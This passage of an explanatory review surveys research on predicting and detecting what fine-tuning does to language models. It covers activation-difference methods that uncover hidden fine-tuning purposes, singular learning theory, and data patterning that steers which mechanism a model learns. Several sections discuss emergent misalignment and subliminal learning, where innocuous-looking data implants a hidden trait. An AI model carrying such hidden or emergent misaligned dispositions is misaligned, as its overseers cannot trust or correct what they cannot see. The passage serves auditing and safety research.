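The bracket with its factor of ½ is the average slope of E between the start and the expected end. The forecast is an average over ten values of K because nobody knows the right distance in advance.

They compared the results with the 50 most important parts of a fully fine-tuned Mistral-7B on four simple language tasks, such as completing a sentence with "he" or "she". Importance scores from the model before fine-tuning identified 9 to 13 of the 50, depending on the task and on whether neurons or whole weight matrices were scored. The forecast identified 14 to 18, which is better but still leaves out about two thirds.

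The forecast was also not made entirely in advance, because choosing K required fully fine-tuned models. The best range of K differed from task to task, and the researchers found it by checking which values best matched the fully fine-tuned model. They also trained a small network to choose K, but that training relied on matches with fully fine-tuned models too. Every task had a one-token answer, so the method has not yet been tested on the long responses of ordinary post-training.

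Training only the parts that the forecast selected worked well. On arithmetic, updating the fifth of neurons that the forecast ranked highest gave 98.8% accuracy, compared with 55.8% for neurons chosen from the original model and 43.8% for random ones. But training every neuron gave only 15.7%, surprisingly low for such a simple task. All the methods shared the same training settings, which may have suited training a subset of neurons better than training all of them, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

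Nearly all of the forecast came from the trial run, with the original importance E(θ0) making up less than a tenth even for the highest-ranked parts. If these runs had stayed in the linear regime, the gradients would hardly have changed and the original scores should have remained accurate. The low overlap therefore suggests that fine-tuning was far from linear in these runs.

Other evidence points towards stability. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) ranked the neurons of two open models, OLMoE and Instella, by importance at successive stages of training. The median correlation between the rankings before and after supervised fine-tuning was 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in Instella, and the later stages of post-training barely changed the order. The two findings are compatible because a ranking of all neurons can stay nearly the same while its top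 50 places change, and only a few neurons may matter for a newly learned task. A map of the pretrained model may therefore stay broadly right through post-training but be wrong about the parts that a particular round of fine-tuning will use.

### Reading a model after fine-tuning

Interpretability tools do much better once the fine-tuned model exists. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, worked out what a model had been fine-tuned on without seeing the data. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens:

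δ = average of h(x; θ1) − h(x; θ0)

δ was related to the fine-tuning even though the texts were not. For a model trained on risky financial advice, δ translated into the words "stocks", "options" and "investments". For the cat-loving student from the subliminal-learning experiments, it translated into "cat" and "kitty", even though that student had been trained only on numbers. Amplifying δ inside the fine-tuned model made it write text resembling its training data.

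GPT-5 then tried to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning in 33 models of 1 to 32 billion weights. With this information, it was more than twice as good at finding the general purpose as when it could only chat with the models, and over 30 times as good at finding specific details.

None of this predicts fine-tuning, because δ contains the activations of θ1, and someone who has θ1 can test it directly. The method also works from the changed model back to its data, while a forecaster has the data and wants to know about the changed model. A developer who trained on risky financial advice learns little from being told that the topic was finance. The method is more useful to someone who receives a model from others, or who suspects that harmless-looking data carried something hidden, as the numbers did.

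The traces may also be specific to narrow fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues suspect that they come from overfitting to something all the training examples share, and mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces. They warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor substitutes for models trained more broadly, such as chat assistants. The same warning applies to much of the evidence on emergent misalignment.

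### Singular learning theory

The tools covered so far try to describe a trained network. Other researchers study why training settles on one internal mechanism when several would fit the data. The position paper *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that the training data shapes a model's internal structure, which in turn determines how the model generalises. Because two networks can fit the same data with different internal mechanisms, the paper argues that testing alone cannot make a widely used system safe.

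Their mathematical starting point is singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights give the same function. Its central quantity, the local learning coefficient λ, measures how tightly a solution constrains the weights. Near the solution, the weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a region. Halving ε shrinks the region's volume by a factor of about 2^λ. For example, if the loss is w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc whose area halves, so λ is 1. If the loss is only w₁², w₂ can take any value, so the region is a strip and λ is ½. In this theory, a solution with a lower λ counts as simpler.

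Bayesian inference with n training examples favours the solution with the lower value of

nL + λ log n

where L is the average loss on an example. If two solutions fit equally well, the one with the lower λ wins. A simpler solution can even win when it fits worse. Suppose it has an extra loss of 0.01 per example but a λ that is lower by 10. With 6,000 examples, the extra loss costs 60 and the simplicity saves 87, so the simpler solution wins. With 60,000 examples, the figures are 600 and 110, and the more accurate one wins. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about cases in which the simpler solution is misaligned.

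The formula addresses the third requirement because it turns the question of which explanation the model will favour into a comparison of two measurable numbers. But it includes only the loss and complexity of each solution, not where training began, which is an important gap in a theory of fine-tuning. One could represent fine-tuning with a prior concentrated around θ0, but the distance from θ0 to each solution would then enter only through smaller terms that the formula omits. With a few thousand examples and billions of weights, those terms may well decide the outcome.

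The theory also describes Bayesian inference, whereas developers train with gradient descent. Researchers have some evidence that the two favour similar solutions, but no general proof.

### Choosing data to select a mechanism

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) use the theory in reverse to find training data that will produce a chosen mechanism. They rely on susceptibilities, which measure how some aspect of a model's structure would respond if one kind of text became slightly more common in the data. One such aspect is how freely an attention head's weights can vary without raising the loss. They estimate a susceptibility by sampling many weight settings near the trained ones and checking whether the loss due to that head rises and falls with the loss on a given token.

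If χ is the table of susceptibilities, a small change dh in the mixture of data changes the structural measurements by

dμ = χ dh

Solving this equation for dh gives the smallest change in the data that should produce a desired dμ. Wang and Murfet contrast susceptibilities, which describe a model's sensitivity to data, with sparse autoencoders, which describe the model's state on a given input. Sensitivity to data is closer to what someone forecasting the results of fine-tuning needs to know.

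They first tried it on a language model with 3 million parameters, which learns to continue a repeated phrase by finding its earlier occurrence. They used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely tied to this mechanism. When they trained new models with no weight on those tokens, the mechanism hardly formed. When they doubled or quadrupled the weight, it formed earlier.

Their other experiment is a small version of the choice between two explanations. Three-layer transformers learned to judge whether a string of brackets is properly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested, so a model can fit the data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two numbers. Its answers on the omitted strings show which rule it learned.

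Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in models that had learned each rule, then added strings that should make one rule more complex. Both rules classify every added string in the same way. They trained 100 new models on each dataset:

| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| Strings chosen to make nesting more complex | 0.004 |
| Strings chosen to make counting more complex | 0.497 |

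When the strings chosen against nesting were added, all 100 models learned to count. A forecaster who looked only at which rules fit the data would have had no reason to expect any change. The other addition also worked, but it was meant to raise λ for counting and instead lowered λ for both rules, and more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear approximation. Because the method mispredicted how λ would change, it may fail on other tasks.

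Both experiments changed the data from the start of training, so they did not test how a pretrained model responds to fine-tuning. The bracket experiment also needed models that had already learned each rule. For emergent misalignment, researchers would similarly have to make and compare two models, one that only writes insecure code and one that is malicious everywhere. By then, they would already know about the side effect they wanted to predict.

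One piece of evidence bears on whether a flat region of the loss explains emergent misalignment. Nadaf looked for a direction in weight space along which the model could become misaligned with almost no increase in loss, and found none. The loss rose with the square of the distance, as it did in random directions, and the total curvature was about seven times as high. This counts against the simple explanation that misalignment spreads because nothing in the pretrained model resists it. It does not refute singular learning theory, because λ depends on the volume of a region in many dimensions, and a few straight lines can miss most of that region.

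Yang and Park's city models would allow a more direct test, because they are small enough for these measurements and their results after fine-tuning are already available. If susceptibilities or local learning coefficients measured before fine-tuning predicted which models generalised well, the theory would have revealed a property of θ0 that pretraining loss and simple geometry do not.
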